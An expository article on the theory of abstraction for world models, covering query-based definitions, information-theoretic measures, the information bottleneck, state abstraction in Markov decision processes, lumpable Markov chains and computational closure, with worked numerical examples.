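# Theory of abstraction for world models: how high-level summaries of a system are chosen and validated

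## What is a high-level summary of a system?

The theory of abstraction studies how a small model can stand in for a large, detailed system, and when a conclusion that holds in the model also holds in the system. It draws on probability theory, information theory and the philosophy of science. A road map of New York, for example, leaves out street widths, potholes and power lines, but a driver can still use it to get from Times Square to Central Park. Similarly, the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, gives the pressure p of a gas from three numbers: its volume V, its temperature T and the amount of gas n (R is a constant). For ordinary air, it is accurate to well within one percent. A full mechanical description of a litre of air at room temperature would list six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, for each of roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules.

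The *low-level model* is the detailed description of the system, here the position and velocity of every molecule. The *high-level model* is a smaller description, here the temperature, volume and amount of gas. The *abstraction map* is the function that takes each low-level state to the high-level state that summarises it. It discards detail by sending an enormous number of molecular arrangements to the same temperature. A *query* is a question about the system that the high-level model should be able to answer, such as whether the pressure exceeds two atmospheres.

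The road map and the gas law differ in how much of the original arrangement they keep, a difference the researcher John Wentworth discusses with a reader in the comments on his post *Public Static What is Abstraction*. A road map leaves out much of a city's detail but keeps its layout, so a junction on the map still corresponds to a place. The gas law treats the whole gas as a single object with no parts. The equations of fluid flow fall between the two, because they average over the molecules in each small cell of space but keep the cells where they are. In all three cases, the high-level quantities are new variables computed from the old ones.

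### A definition by queries

Wentworth's earlier post, *What is Abstraction?*, starts with a low-level model L and a set of queries Q about it, each with a probability for every possible answer. The high-level model keeps all the information in L that affects those probabilities and discards the rest. Two low-level states can therefore be merged into one high-level state if and only if they give the same probabilities for every query. The smallest model that meets this condition is equivalent to the full table of probabilities P(Q | L).

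Such a table would be impractical to use, but it can have a compact equivalent. For a gas near equilibrium, the temperature, volume and number of particles of each type are enough to answer any query about large-scale measurements. Real summaries usually also contain some extra information. A paper map, for example, has a colour and a weight, which have nothing to do with the streets.

### Measuring what a summary keeps

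Information theory lets us measure the information that bears on a query. For example, suppose a toy gas has three molecules, A, B and C, each equally likely to be in the left or right half of a box, independently of the others. The low-level state X specifies which half each molecule is in, so it has eight possible values. The summary N is the number of molecules on the left.

The *entropy* of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Eight equally likely arrangements have an entropy of 3 bits. The summary N takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is about 1.81 bits.

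*Conditional entropy*, H(X | N), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once N is known. If N is 0 or 3, only one arrangement is possible and no uncertainty remains. If N is 1 or 2, which happens three times in four, three arrangements are equally likely and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits remain. H(X | N) is therefore about 1.19 bits, which is the average amount of detail the summary discards.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(Q; N) = H(Q) − H(Q | N). Let the query Q be whether molecule A is on the left, which is initially uncertain by 1 bit. Knowing N leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty on average, so N supplies 0.31 bits. Now let the query be whether most of the molecules are on the left. N determines the answer, so it supplies the full bit. N also contains information this query doesn't need, and Wentworth's construction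 would shrink the summary from 1.81 bits to the single bit "most" or "not most".

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose a boiler heats two flats and runs on half of all days. Each flat is warm with probability 0.9 when the boiler runs and 0.1 when it does not, with the outcome for each flat drawn separately. Finding the first flat warm raises the probability that the second is warm from 0.5 to 0.82. But if the boiler is already known to be running, that probability is 0.9 whether or not the first flat is warm.

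A *Bayes net* is a diagram of such relations. It has a point for each variable and arrows into each variable from the ones on which it directly depends, so here one arrow runs from the boiler to each flat. To read it, multiply together the probability of each variable given the variables that point to it. The probability that the boiler runs and both flats are warm is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The missing arrow between the flats expresses their conditional independence. (A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, from which one can compute what happens when somebody forces it to a value.)

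A summary loses no information about a query Q exactly when Q is conditionally independent of the full state X given the summary. In symbols, P(Q | X) = P(Q | f(X)), where f is the abstraction map. Processing X cannot add information about Q, so the mutual information I(Q; f(X)) is at most I(Q; X), and the two are equal exactly when this condition holds.

These measures ignore how much computation it takes to extract the information from a summary. One reader of *What is Abstraction?* asked about an encrypted summary whose key was hidden behind a very hard computational problem. Nobody could use this summary, yet it is as good as the unencrypted version by every measure above. Wentworth replied that he had assumed unlimited computing power, and that he expected a version of probability theory for limited reasoners to rule such cases out. Ignoring computation is a gap in the basic definition,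 since ease of use is a large part of why people want summaries.

### Scoring a summary by its errors

Most summaries of real systems lose some information. Programmers say that "all abstractions leak", meaning that some underlying detail always ends up mattering. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) measures an abstraction's quality by how much it leaks.

The first step is to work out what someone who knew only the summary should believe about the system. Millidge does this with the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits what one knows. One then puts the query to this reconstructed system and to the real one, and compares the answers. The comparison usually uses the *KL divergence*, D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which measures in bits how far a distribution q is from the true distribution p and is zero only when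 the two agree.

Suppose N is 2 in the toy gas. The maximum entropy distribution treats the three possible arrangements as equally likely, so the probability that molecule A is on the left is 2/3. If A is on the left, the divergence is log₂(3/2), about 0.58 bits. If A is on the right, it is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The average over all eight arrangements is 0.69 bits, which equals the uncertainty about A that remains once N is known. The error for the query about the majority is zero. Millidge then averages over the queries, weighted by how often each comes up, so the summary would score 0.34 bits for a user who asks these two questions equally often.

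Queries vary in how much of the low-level state they require. The most demanding query requires all of it, and Millidge shows that finding the best summary for that query alone amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of fitting a model to data. On this view, classical statistics is a special case in which the user wants to recover the entire state. At the other extreme, some queries have the same answer whatever the state of the system, so every summary is perfect for them.

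Maximum entropy reconstruction can add error beyond what the summary causes. Suppose molecule A tends to stick to the left wall and spends 90 percent of its time there. With N equal to 2, the reconstruction still gives a 2/3 chance that A is on the left, while someone who knew of the stickiness would put it at about 95 percent. The maximum entropy distribution can also be very hard to compute for complicated summaries, so Millidge suggests learning a shortcut that goes directly from the summary to the answer. Engineers already use the gas law this way, calculating the pressure without reconstructing the molecules.

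### Omission and distortion

Philosophers of science distinguish abstraction, which omits a truth, from idealisation, which asserts a falsehood. Stuart and Kozlov, in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, trace the distinction to Ernan McMullin's work in 1985 and attribute this version of it to Martin Thomson-Jones (2005). A road map without potholes is an abstraction, since everything on it can still be true. The frictionless plane of school physics is an idealisation, since every real plane has some friction. Under the query-based definition, an idealisation can also be a good abstraction, and Millidge counts the frictionless plane as one whenever friction hardly affects the answers the user wants. Many useful summaries both omit and distort. *Mathematics and Mathematics Education in the 21st Century* (2022) presents Harry Beck's map of the London Underground as an earlier map with the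 unnecessary information removed, but Beck also straightened the lines and evened out the gaps between stations. Passengers can safely use his map to find where to change trains, but not to judge whether a journey is short enough to walk.

### The trivial-abstraction problem

If the quality of a summary depends on the queries, a generous choice of queries can make any summary look good. Wentworth raises this objection to his own construction in *What is Abstraction?*. One of his examples is the sentence "I am going to play tennis", which lets a friend predict that the speaker will soon be holding a racket and probably will not answer his phone. The queries this sentence should support are hard to specify in advance. Defining them as all the questions whose answers become more or less likely when the friend hears the sentence fits the queries to the summary, and any summary can pass that test.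 "Molecule C is on the left" becomes a perfect summary of the toy gas for the single query of where molecule C is, and a street map of Paris becomes a perfect summary of New York for queries whose answers never vary. Wentworth concludes that a definition this permissive is not very useful.

A similar problem arose in an older debate about when a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that philosophers including Hilary Putnam first proposed that a system does so if its states can be mapped to those of the computation so that changes in one match changes in the other. With no limit on the mapping, this condition is far too easy to meet, because one could label the successive states of a rock with the successive steps of a calculation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also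 divide into parts whose causal relations match the structure of the computation.

Artificial neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on large numbers of adjustable numerical settings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping will match any network perfectly to any algorithm, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states in the network. The paper also tests language models with random settings, before any training, on completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The untrained models could not do this task, but under some mappings they still appeared to follow the correct algorithm. They scored 100 percent on a test that swaps internal values between inputs and checks whether the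 output changes as it should under the algorithm.

Wentworth's version of the problem comes from freedom in choosing the queries, and the neural network version comes from freedom in choosing the abstraction map. Solving one version does not solve the other, so a theory of abstraction has to specify which queries count and also restrict the map. Otherwise, a sufficiently elaborate map could itself perform the computation that the system was supposed to perform.

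### Which queries count?

The simplest way to choose the queries is to take them from the user's purpose. A driver needs routes and a road engineer needs potholes, so they need different maps of the same street. This is Millidge's starting point, and it is reasonable, but it means that a strange purpose can justify a strange concept. A reader of *What is Abstraction?* imagined two friends who want as many DNA sequences as possible whose MD5 hash (a scrambled numerical fingerprint of a piece of data) is a prime number, which makes "has a prime hash" a good concept for them.

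The criterion of closed dynamics does not depend on what anyone wants from the summary. Here the queries are about the summary's own future. A summary meets the criterion if its present value predicts its later values as well as the full low-level state would. One can then run the high-level model forward without looking at the low-level details again.

A summary that predicts a system's behaviour may still fail when somebody interferes with the system, so a third criterion is that the summary responds correctly to interventions. Geiger and colleagues require that changing the low-level system and then summarising the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the high-level model. The summary must then answer questions of the form "what would happen if someone set this variable to that value?"

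The remaining answer relies on agreement between observers. Wentworth replied to the DNA example that some information is useful for far more goals than other information. Writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with almost any goal that involves DNA, while prime hashes help with very few. *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) gives the reason to expect different minds to converge on the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction. It has no use for the motion of each of the cat's hairs, because noise wipes out those effects before they reach the mouse in any form it could predict. The same would be true of an observer with quite different goals. Wentworth also claims that such summaries are a property of the world itself. Another reader of his post rejected this outright, arguing that ideas are in the mind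 and that different sets of ideas can suit different observations.

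## How does a purpose decide what a summary should keep?

A recording of speech contains both the speaker's words and the sound of their voice. A transcript takes far fewer bits and is an excellent summary for someone who wants the words, but it is almost useless for identifying the speaker. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) use speech in *The information bottleneck method* to argue that "a good summary" has no clear meaning until the user specifies what it should be informative about.

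In rate distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, what a summary should keep depends on a distortion function, which gives a penalty for replacing each signal with each possible summary. Nobody knows the correct penalties for speech, which depend on how the ear and brain process sound, and even on the sounds a listener heard as a child. Tishby and colleagues replace the penalties with a second variable, Y, that the user cares about. Y might be the transcript if the aim is to recognise words, or the speaker's name if it is to recognise people.

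### The information bottleneck

Let X be the state of the system, Y the relevant variable and T the summary. One computes T from X alone, possibly with some randomness. The best summary is the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The summary T should keep little information about the system, I(X;T), and supply much information about Y, I(T;Y). The number β sets how much weight the second quantity gets relative to the first. When β is 0, information about Y has no weight, and the best summary puts every state into a single group. As β grows without limit, the best summary keeps every distinction that has any bearing on Y. In between, an extra bit of description is worth keeping only if it supplies at least 1/β bits about Y. At β = 10, for example, it must supply at least a tenth of a bit.

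Suppose a barometer has four equally likely readings: very low, low, high and very high. The probability of rain the next day is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Let X be the reading, and let Y be 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. Before anyone looks at the barometer, the chance of rain is 0.5, so the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. The exact reading leaves 0.595 bits of uncertainty on average, so it supplies 0.405 bits of information about Y.

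Now merge the two lower readings into one group and the two higher readings into another. The chance of rain is 0.85 in one group and 0.15 in the other, which leaves 0.610 bits of uncertainty. The description has shrunk from 2 bits to 1, but the information about rain has fallen only from 0.405 to 0.390 bits. Other groupings of the same size do much worse:

| Grouping | Bits kept about the reading | Bits supplied about rain |
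|---|---|---|
| All four readings separate | 2 | 0.405 |
| Very low with low; high with very high | 1 | 0.390 |
| Very low with high; low with very high | 1 | 0.007 |
| Very low with very high; low with high | 1 | 0 |
| All four readings together | 0 | 0 |

The chance of rain is 0.5 in both groups of the grouping that gives no information about rain. If each reading can belong to only one group, the information bottleneck puts all four readings in one group when β is below about 2.6, splits them into the two sensible pairs when β is between about 2.6 and about 70, and keeps all four separate when β is higher.

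A summary that loses no information about Y is called a sufficient statistic, and the smallest such summary is a minimal sufficient statistic. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the bottleneck as a response to the fact that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special distributions. In the barometer example, all four readings give different chances of rain, so any merger loses some information, though merging the right pairs loses very little.

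### Finding the summary step by step

The four-reading problem is small enough to check every grouping by hand. For larger problems, Tishby and colleagues give an algorithm. It starts from a guess at p(t|x), the probability of assigning state x to group t, and then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how common each group is: p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x).
2. Calculate how likely each value of Y is within each group: p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t).
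3. Reassign every state, favouring groups that are common and whose predictions about Y resemble its own: p(t|x) = p(t) 2^(−βD) / Z.

Here D is the KL divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|t), in bits, and Z scales the probabilities for each state so that they add up to 1. The divergence has the same role as the penalty in the older theory, but nobody has to choose it, because it follows from the decision to preserve information about Y.

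In the barometer example with β = 10, a poor starting guess puts "very low" alone in group A and the other three readings in group B. The first two steps give A a probability of 0.25 and a 0.9 chance of rain, and B a probability of 0.75 and a 0.37 chance of rain. The reading "low" has a 0.8 chance of rain, so it is in the wrong group. Its divergence is 0.06 bits from A and 0.57 bits from B, so the third step gives A a weight of 0.25 × 2^(−0.64), or about 0.160, and B a weight of 0.75 × 2^(−5.68), or about 0.015. "Low" now belongs to A with probability 0.92. After one more round, every reading is in the sensible pair with probability above 0.999.

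Tishby and colleagues prove that the steps converge, but not that they reach the best summary. If the initial guess pairs "very low" with "very high", both groups have a 0.5 chance of rain, so the third step splits each reading evenly between them, and further steps change nothing. The result scores 0, whereas the sensible pairs score 1 − 10 × 0.390 = −2.9 (lower is better). Starting with β near zero and raising it slowly can reduce this risk. For the barometer, the single group splits in two at β = 2. The new groups are almost identical at first and become more distinct as β rises.

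### Summaries made for acting

People often use a summary to decide what to do, which raises a further problem because each action changes the state in which they make the next decision. The standard model of this situation is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. The *agent* is the person or program that makes the decisions. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A state abstraction is an abstraction map that merges some of the states, so that the agent treats them alike.

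*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the earlier proposals into one scheme with five types of abstraction. The table lists them from strictest to most permissive. Each example is a pair of rooms, with the actions left and right, that the type can merge. After the first row, each pair is also one that the type in the row above would keep separate.

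| What the summary preserves | When it can merge two states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reward and transition model | Each action pays the same and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities | Both actions pay 3 and end the task in either room |
| The value of each action under every policy | Each action earns the same total, however the agent behaves afterwards | One room pays 3 now; the other pays 0 now and 3 next, whatever the agent does |
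| The value of each action under the best policy | Each action earns the same total if the agent behaves perfectly afterwards | One room pays 3 now; the other pays 0 now, then 3 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one |
| The best action and its value | The same action is best and earns the same total | Both actions pay 3 in one room; left pays 2 and right pays 3 in the other |
| The best action only | The same action is best | Both actions pay 3 in one room; left pays 0 and right pays 1 in the other |

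The strictest condition is called *bisimulation*. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains that it builds on lumpability, the property that a random process still follows its own probabilistic rule after its states are merged.

The most permissive type can fail, even though an agent that knows the best action in every state seems to need nothing else. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example, restated here with rooms. From the start, the agent chooses left or right. Left gives no reward and leads to a rich room, where either action gives a reward of 3. Right gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor room, where left gives 0 and right gives 1. The task ends after the second choice. Going left and then right is optimal, with a total reward of 3, while going right at the start gives a total of at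 most 2.

Right is a best action in both rooms, so a summary that preserves only the best action can merge them. An agent that has to learn from experience using this summary sees both actions at the start lead to the same merged room. If it estimates that room's value as V, it values left at 0 + V and right at 1 + V. Whatever the value of V, it goes right, ends up in the poor room every time, and earns 2. To choose well at the start, the agent needs to know that the two rooms have very different values, but the summary has merged them. Jong and Stone credit Andrew McCallum with the general point that the distinctions needed to express the best policy may not be enough to learn it.

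Walsh, Li and Littman show in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that the best policy for the merged problem is also best for the original problem under every type of summary except the one that preserves only the best action. Q-learning, a standard learning method, keeps an estimate of the total reward each action will bring, and after each step moves it towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. It reaches the best policy under the three strictest types. When the summary preserves the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle if the agent keeps changing its behaviour, although the highest estimates still belong to the best actions. Q-learning can settle on a bad policy when the summary preserves only the best action.

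Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search directly among policies may still work. In the two-room problem, one could try all four policies that the merged summary allows. Going left and then right earns 3, which beats going right at the start, so the comparison finds a best plan. The summary is adequate for carrying out the plan and for finding it by comparing policies, but not for Q-learning.

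The two rooms also show that a user who knows the purpose can still choose the wrong relevant variable Y. Suppose somebody used the bottleneck to summarise the rooms and took Y to be the best action, which is "right" in both. Merging the rooms would lose no information about Y, so the method would accept the summary that misleads the learner.

Jong and Stone's remedy is to use such a summary only within a limited routine. They test it on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid, which collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and drives to a destination. A full description has 500 states. The destination matters only once the passenger is on board. Jong and Stone had a program learn the task 25 times, then tested statistically whether one action was best for every destination. They found the destination irrelevant wherever the taxi was when the passenger was waiting at one corner, but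 relevant once the passenger was on board, except at four squares where driving north is always a best action. An agent can treat "behave as if the destination did not exist" as one more action that lasts for several steps, and learn to avoid it where it does badly.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact conditions of this kind allow no merging in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. The alternative is to merge states that are nearly alike and bound the resulting loss of reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number below 1. If the merged states' action values under the best policy differ by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.01 could reduce the agent's total discounted reward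 by up to 2 points out of a possible 10. This is a worst case, but small errors in individual states can add up to a large loss over a long task.

### When the purpose changes

An engineer who suspects that the barometer's needle sticks at the ends of the dial wants to know whether a reading is extreme, meaning very low or very high. The best two-group summary for predicting rain gives her no information about this, because each group contains one extreme reading and one moderate reading. Pairing "very low" with "very high", which was useless for predicting rain, gives her the full bit she needs. A summary that served both purposes perfectly would have to keep all four readings separate, so it would not compress them.

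The bottleneck handles each purpose correctly once somebody has specified it. It requires the joint distribution of X and Y, which one usually has to estimate from data, and Tishby and colleagues leave that problem aside. It also gives no way to choose between rain and sticking needles as Y, and a good score for one Y doesn't prove that the summary is valid for another. The method replaces the question of which summary to use with the question of which variable the user cares about. That helps a weather forecaster, who can easily name that variable, but not somebody building a general picture of the world, who doesn't know what questions will come up.

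The same difficulty arises when agents carry a summary from one task to another. Walsh and colleagues solve several sample problems, find which variables each type of abstraction keeps, and then keep a variable in a new problem if it mattered in any of the samples. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and can also change a colour and a counter. A summary that preserves the value of every action under the best policy must keep both coordinates and the colour, because the cost of changing the colour depends on the current colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the two coordinates. One that preserves only the best action needs a single coordinate, but standard planning methods find a worse policy when they use it in new problems.

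Their guarantees depend on many samples and on new problems coming from the same source as the old ones. No reward in these problems depends on the counter, so none of the summaries keeps it, and even the strictest type of abstraction could drop it. If a later task rewarded the agent for reaching a particular count, the agent would need information that the summary had discarded.

One response is to choose a summary for a range of tasks. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions whose guarantees hold over a probability distribution of tasks. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an abstraction meant for reuse should focus on what the tasks have in common. This is a sensible way to protect against small changes of purpose, but someone still has to specify which tasks are likely.

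Other recent work makes summaries smaller by tying them more closely to a purpose. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each state by how often a particular policy visits it, which produces much smaller models than exact bisimulation. The drawback is that the result depends on the policy. In one of the paper's examples, an endless chain of positions, the summary works if the policy always moves left but collapses if it always moves right, because the first two positions then get no weight and the agent sees only zero reward. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) fits its summaries to a language model that acts as an agent with a fixed policy. It does not retrain the model afterwards or require the summary to preserve how the environment works. That suits a user who will keep the same agent, but a different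 agent might need details that the summary has dropped.

A summary that preserves the whole reward and transition model is safer, because it supports planning with any policy defined on the merged states. But the reward still determines which differences matter. Without it, one could merge every state into a single state that every action leads back to. The summary's future would then be perfectly predictable, but the summary would contain no information about the system.

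## When does a summary obey laws of its own?

A digital clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds changes state once a second. Someone who sees only the seconds can predict all their later values, since 42 always leads to 43 and 59 to 0. The current minutes are not enough to predict later minutes, because whether 17 turns into 18 at the next tick depends on the seconds. A summary has *closure*, as the seconds do, when someone who sees only the summary can predict its future as well as someone who sees the full low-level state.

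Closure can be drawn as a square with two routes from one corner to the opposite one. Let F be the rule that moves the low-level state x forward by one step, f the abstraction map, and G a rule that moves the summary forward. The summary is closed if some G satisfies

f(F(x)) = G(f(x)) for every x.

On the left, we let the system evolve and then summarise it, while on the right we summarise it first and then run the high-level model. If the summary is the seconds, both routes give 43 starting from 10:17:42. If the summary is the minutes, no G works, because it would have to send 17 to 17 at 10:17:42 but to 18 at 10:17:59.

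A summary that merges every state into one also satisfies closure, so closure shows that a summary has laws but not that they are worth knowing.

### When states can merge

A *Markov chain* moves among states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. In *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the condition for merging a chain's states into groups. Any two states in the same group must have the same total probability of moving into each group. A chain that meets this condition is *lumpable*.

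Take a chain with three states and the following probabilities:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| State 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

States 1 and 2 behave differently in detail, but each leads to state 3 with probability 0.3, so they can be merged. The new chain stays in the merged group with probability 0.7 and moves to state 3 with probability 0.3. From state 3, it enters the group with probability 0.4 and stays in state 3 with probability 0.6.

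We can check the square by starting with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the three states. One step of the full chain gives 0.34, 0.24 and 0.42, which puts 0.58 in the merged group. Summarising first gives 0.6 and 0.4, and one step of the small chain then puts the same 0.58 in the group (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4). Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, write the condition as PΛ = ΛΠ, where P is the full table of transition probabilities, Λ records which state belongs to which group, and Π is the smaller table. They also cite Kemeny and Snell's result that the condition holds if and only if the merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution.

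If the second row is changed to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), state 1 still leads to state 3 with probability 0.3, but state 2 does so with probability 0.5. Someone who knows only that the chain is in the merged group can't tell which probability applies, so the condition fails.

The merged process can still follow a fixed rule if states 1 and 2 start out equally likely. The chance of moving from the group to state 3 is then 0.4, and whenever the chain stays in the group or returns from state 3, it is again equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2. The merged process therefore stays in the group with probability 0.6 and stays in state 3 with probability 0.6. A chain is *weakly lumpable* if its merged process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. The rule gives the correct long-run frequencies, but an observer who can see the low-level state still makes better forecasts, because she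 knows whether the chance of leaving the group is 0.3 or 0.5.

### Summaries that are nearly closed

Few real systems meet Kemeny and Snell's condition exactly. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) describes the usual way to define nearly meeting it, which is to split the table of probabilities into a lumpable main part and a small perturbation.

Suppose that, for every low-level state, the high-level model's probability of moving into any set of groups is wrong by at most ε. Each step then adds at most ε to the forecast error, so the error after k steps is at most kε. In the altered chain, ε is 0.1. If the chain starts in state 1, the true probabilities of being in state 3 after one, two and three steps are 0.30, 0.43 and 0.48, while the high-level model gives 0.40, 0.48 and 0.50. The error shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02 because the starting state soon has little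 effect on where the chain is. By the third step, the error is well below the bound of 0.3.

In other systems, small differences persist and accumulate. Suppose a model merges a machine that never breaks with one that breaks with probability 0.01 each day. After one day, their chances of having broken differ by one percentage point. After 100 days, they differ by 63 points, and in the long run the second machine is almost certain to break. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) derives a tight bound on how far two nearly equivalent states can differ over a limited number of steps. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) shows that no such guarantee exists for questions without a time limit, such as whether a system ever reaches a given state. A nearly closed summary is therefore valid only for a limited time, which one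 should state with the summary.

Michel and Siegle study the harder task of recovering the probabilities of the low-level states from the summary. They assign each state a fixed weight within its group and divide the group's probability among its members by these weights. Let δ be the largest error that one step adds, summed over all the low-level states. After k steps, the total error is at most the error in the starting distribution plus kδ.

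This bound can rank summaries differently from closure. With equal weights on states 1 and 2, the original, lumpable chain has δ = 0.1. If those two states start out equally likely, the true probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 after one step are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but splitting the small model's forecast for the group evenly gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. The altered chain is not lumpable but has δ = 0, so from the same start its small model recovers every low-level probability exactly at every later step. The lumpable chain is better for forecasting the group reliably from any starting state, while the altered chain is better for recovering low-level probabilities when states 1 and 2 are certain to start out equally likely.

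Michel and Siegle also consider summaries that are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the states, with negative weights allowed. With this freedom, a small model with no error in its dynamics exists at almost any size, but it may be unable to represent the actual starting point. In their example, a chain cycles through three states and starts in the first. One two-number model follows the dynamics perfectly, but one of its equally good starting settings is zero for both numbers, which gives every state a probability of zero at all later times.

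A summary often nearly obeys laws of its own (near closure) when details inside a group settle much faster than the system moves between groups. This difference in speed is also one reason different observers might share concepts.

### Summaries that need a memory

Someone who sees only the clock's minutes can work out the seconds by counting ticks since the minute last changed. They can therefore predict the next value from the history of the minutes, though not from the current minute alone. *Computational mechanics*, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in 1989, is a method for working out how much of a history is needed for prediction.

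The method puts two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. These groups, called *causal states*, and the probabilities of moving between them form a model called an ε-machine. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove in *Computational Mechanics* that the ε-machine is the smallest model that predicts as well as the full history, and that it is essentially unique. In information bottleneck terms, the relevant variable Y is the whole future, and the summary must keep all the history's information about it.

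Consider a string of digits in which 0 is always followed by 1, while a fair coin decides what follows 1. The histories 0101 and 0111 differ, but both end in 1, so both give the same probabilities for everything that comes next. Only the last digit matters, and there are two causal states, "just saw 0" and "just saw 1". Since a 0 comes after half of the 1s and never after a 0, the process spends one third of its time in the first state and two thirds in the second. The entropy of those proportions is

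(1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) ≈ 0.918 bits,

which is the average amount of memory that perfect prediction requires.

Memory in this sense is different from randomness. A sequence of fair coin flips is as random as possible, but it has only one causal state, so it requires no memory. Strictly alternating 0s and 1s require one bit of memory, even though nothing is random after the first digit. The process in the example requires 0.918 bits of memory and produces 0.667 bits of new randomness per digit. Its past supplies only 0.252 bits of information about its future, so an observer has to store more than three times that much to forecast it.

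Crutchfield (2017), in *The Origins of Computational Mechanics*, compares the ε-machine to a system's equations of motion. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) uses ε-machines to define patterns in rows of magnetic spins. It distinguishes causal states to which the process keeps returning from transient ones, which an observer passes through while finding out which state the process is in. In the string of digits, the observer is in a transient state only until the first digit appears.

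A badly chosen summary can need more memory than the system it summarises. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) constructs a three-state chain of this type. For example, suppose states a and b each lead to a, b or c with probability 1/3, while c leads to a or c with probability 1/2. The full chain has two causal states, because a and b predict the same future. Suppose a summary records only whether the chain is in a. The chain can't go from c to b, so the longer it stays away from a, the more likely it is to be in c. The chance of returning to a at the next step is 0.417 after one step away, 0.452 after two and 0.471 after three, rising towards 0.5. Each length of absence therefore needs its own causal state, so the summary has infinitely many.

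### Three kinds of closure

When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on the individual electrons in the circuits. Rosas and colleagues ask when a natural system has a level of description with the same independence. They define three forms of closure, all of which compare histories and not just present values:

- *Informational closure*: the summary's history predicts its future as well as the low-level history does.
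- *Causal closure*: grouping low-level histories by what they predict about the summary gives the same groups as using the summary's own history.
- *Computational closure*: one can obtain the summary's causal states by merging the causal states of the low-level system.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, even though informational closure concerns only how much one can predict, not which distinctions one needs. In computational closure's version of the square, summarising the system and then finding the causal states must give the same result as finding the causal states and then merging them. For summaries of the present low-level state, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

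The two three-state chains show why. In the original chain, states 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for the summary's future, so all three kinds of closure hold. In the altered chain, once it has run long enough to settle down, the summary's own history yields two causal states, one for the merged group and one for state 3. Merging the full chain's three causal states produces these two, so the summary is computationally closed. But the low-level state provides an extra 0.015 bits of information about the summary's next value, so the summary isn't informationally closed. Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme case with four states in two groups. The sequence looks like fair coin flips to an observer who sees only the groups, but the low-level state determines the next group.

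Lumpability connects these definitions to established methods. If a summary merges causal states in a way that meets Kemeny and Snell's condition for lumpability, it is guaranteed to be informationally and causally closed. A merger that is only weakly lumpable guarantees just computational closure, which can be lost if the system's long-run distribution is disturbed.

Rosas and colleagues treat a cause as a difference in the past that makes a difference to the future. They warn that their results support claims about what would happen under other conditions only if the low-level description includes everything relevant. Otherwise, a causally closed summary is just the best available predictor. Interventions on the variables of a high-level model require a separate version of the square.

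Their main examples are:

| System | Closed summary | Why the details don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Gas in two connected chambers | Number of molecules on the left | Every molecule is equally likely to be the next one picked |
| Magnetic spins that flip at random | Total energy | Swapping spins leaves the energy unchanged |
| Random walk on a network of communities | The current community | Every member has the same links to the other communities |
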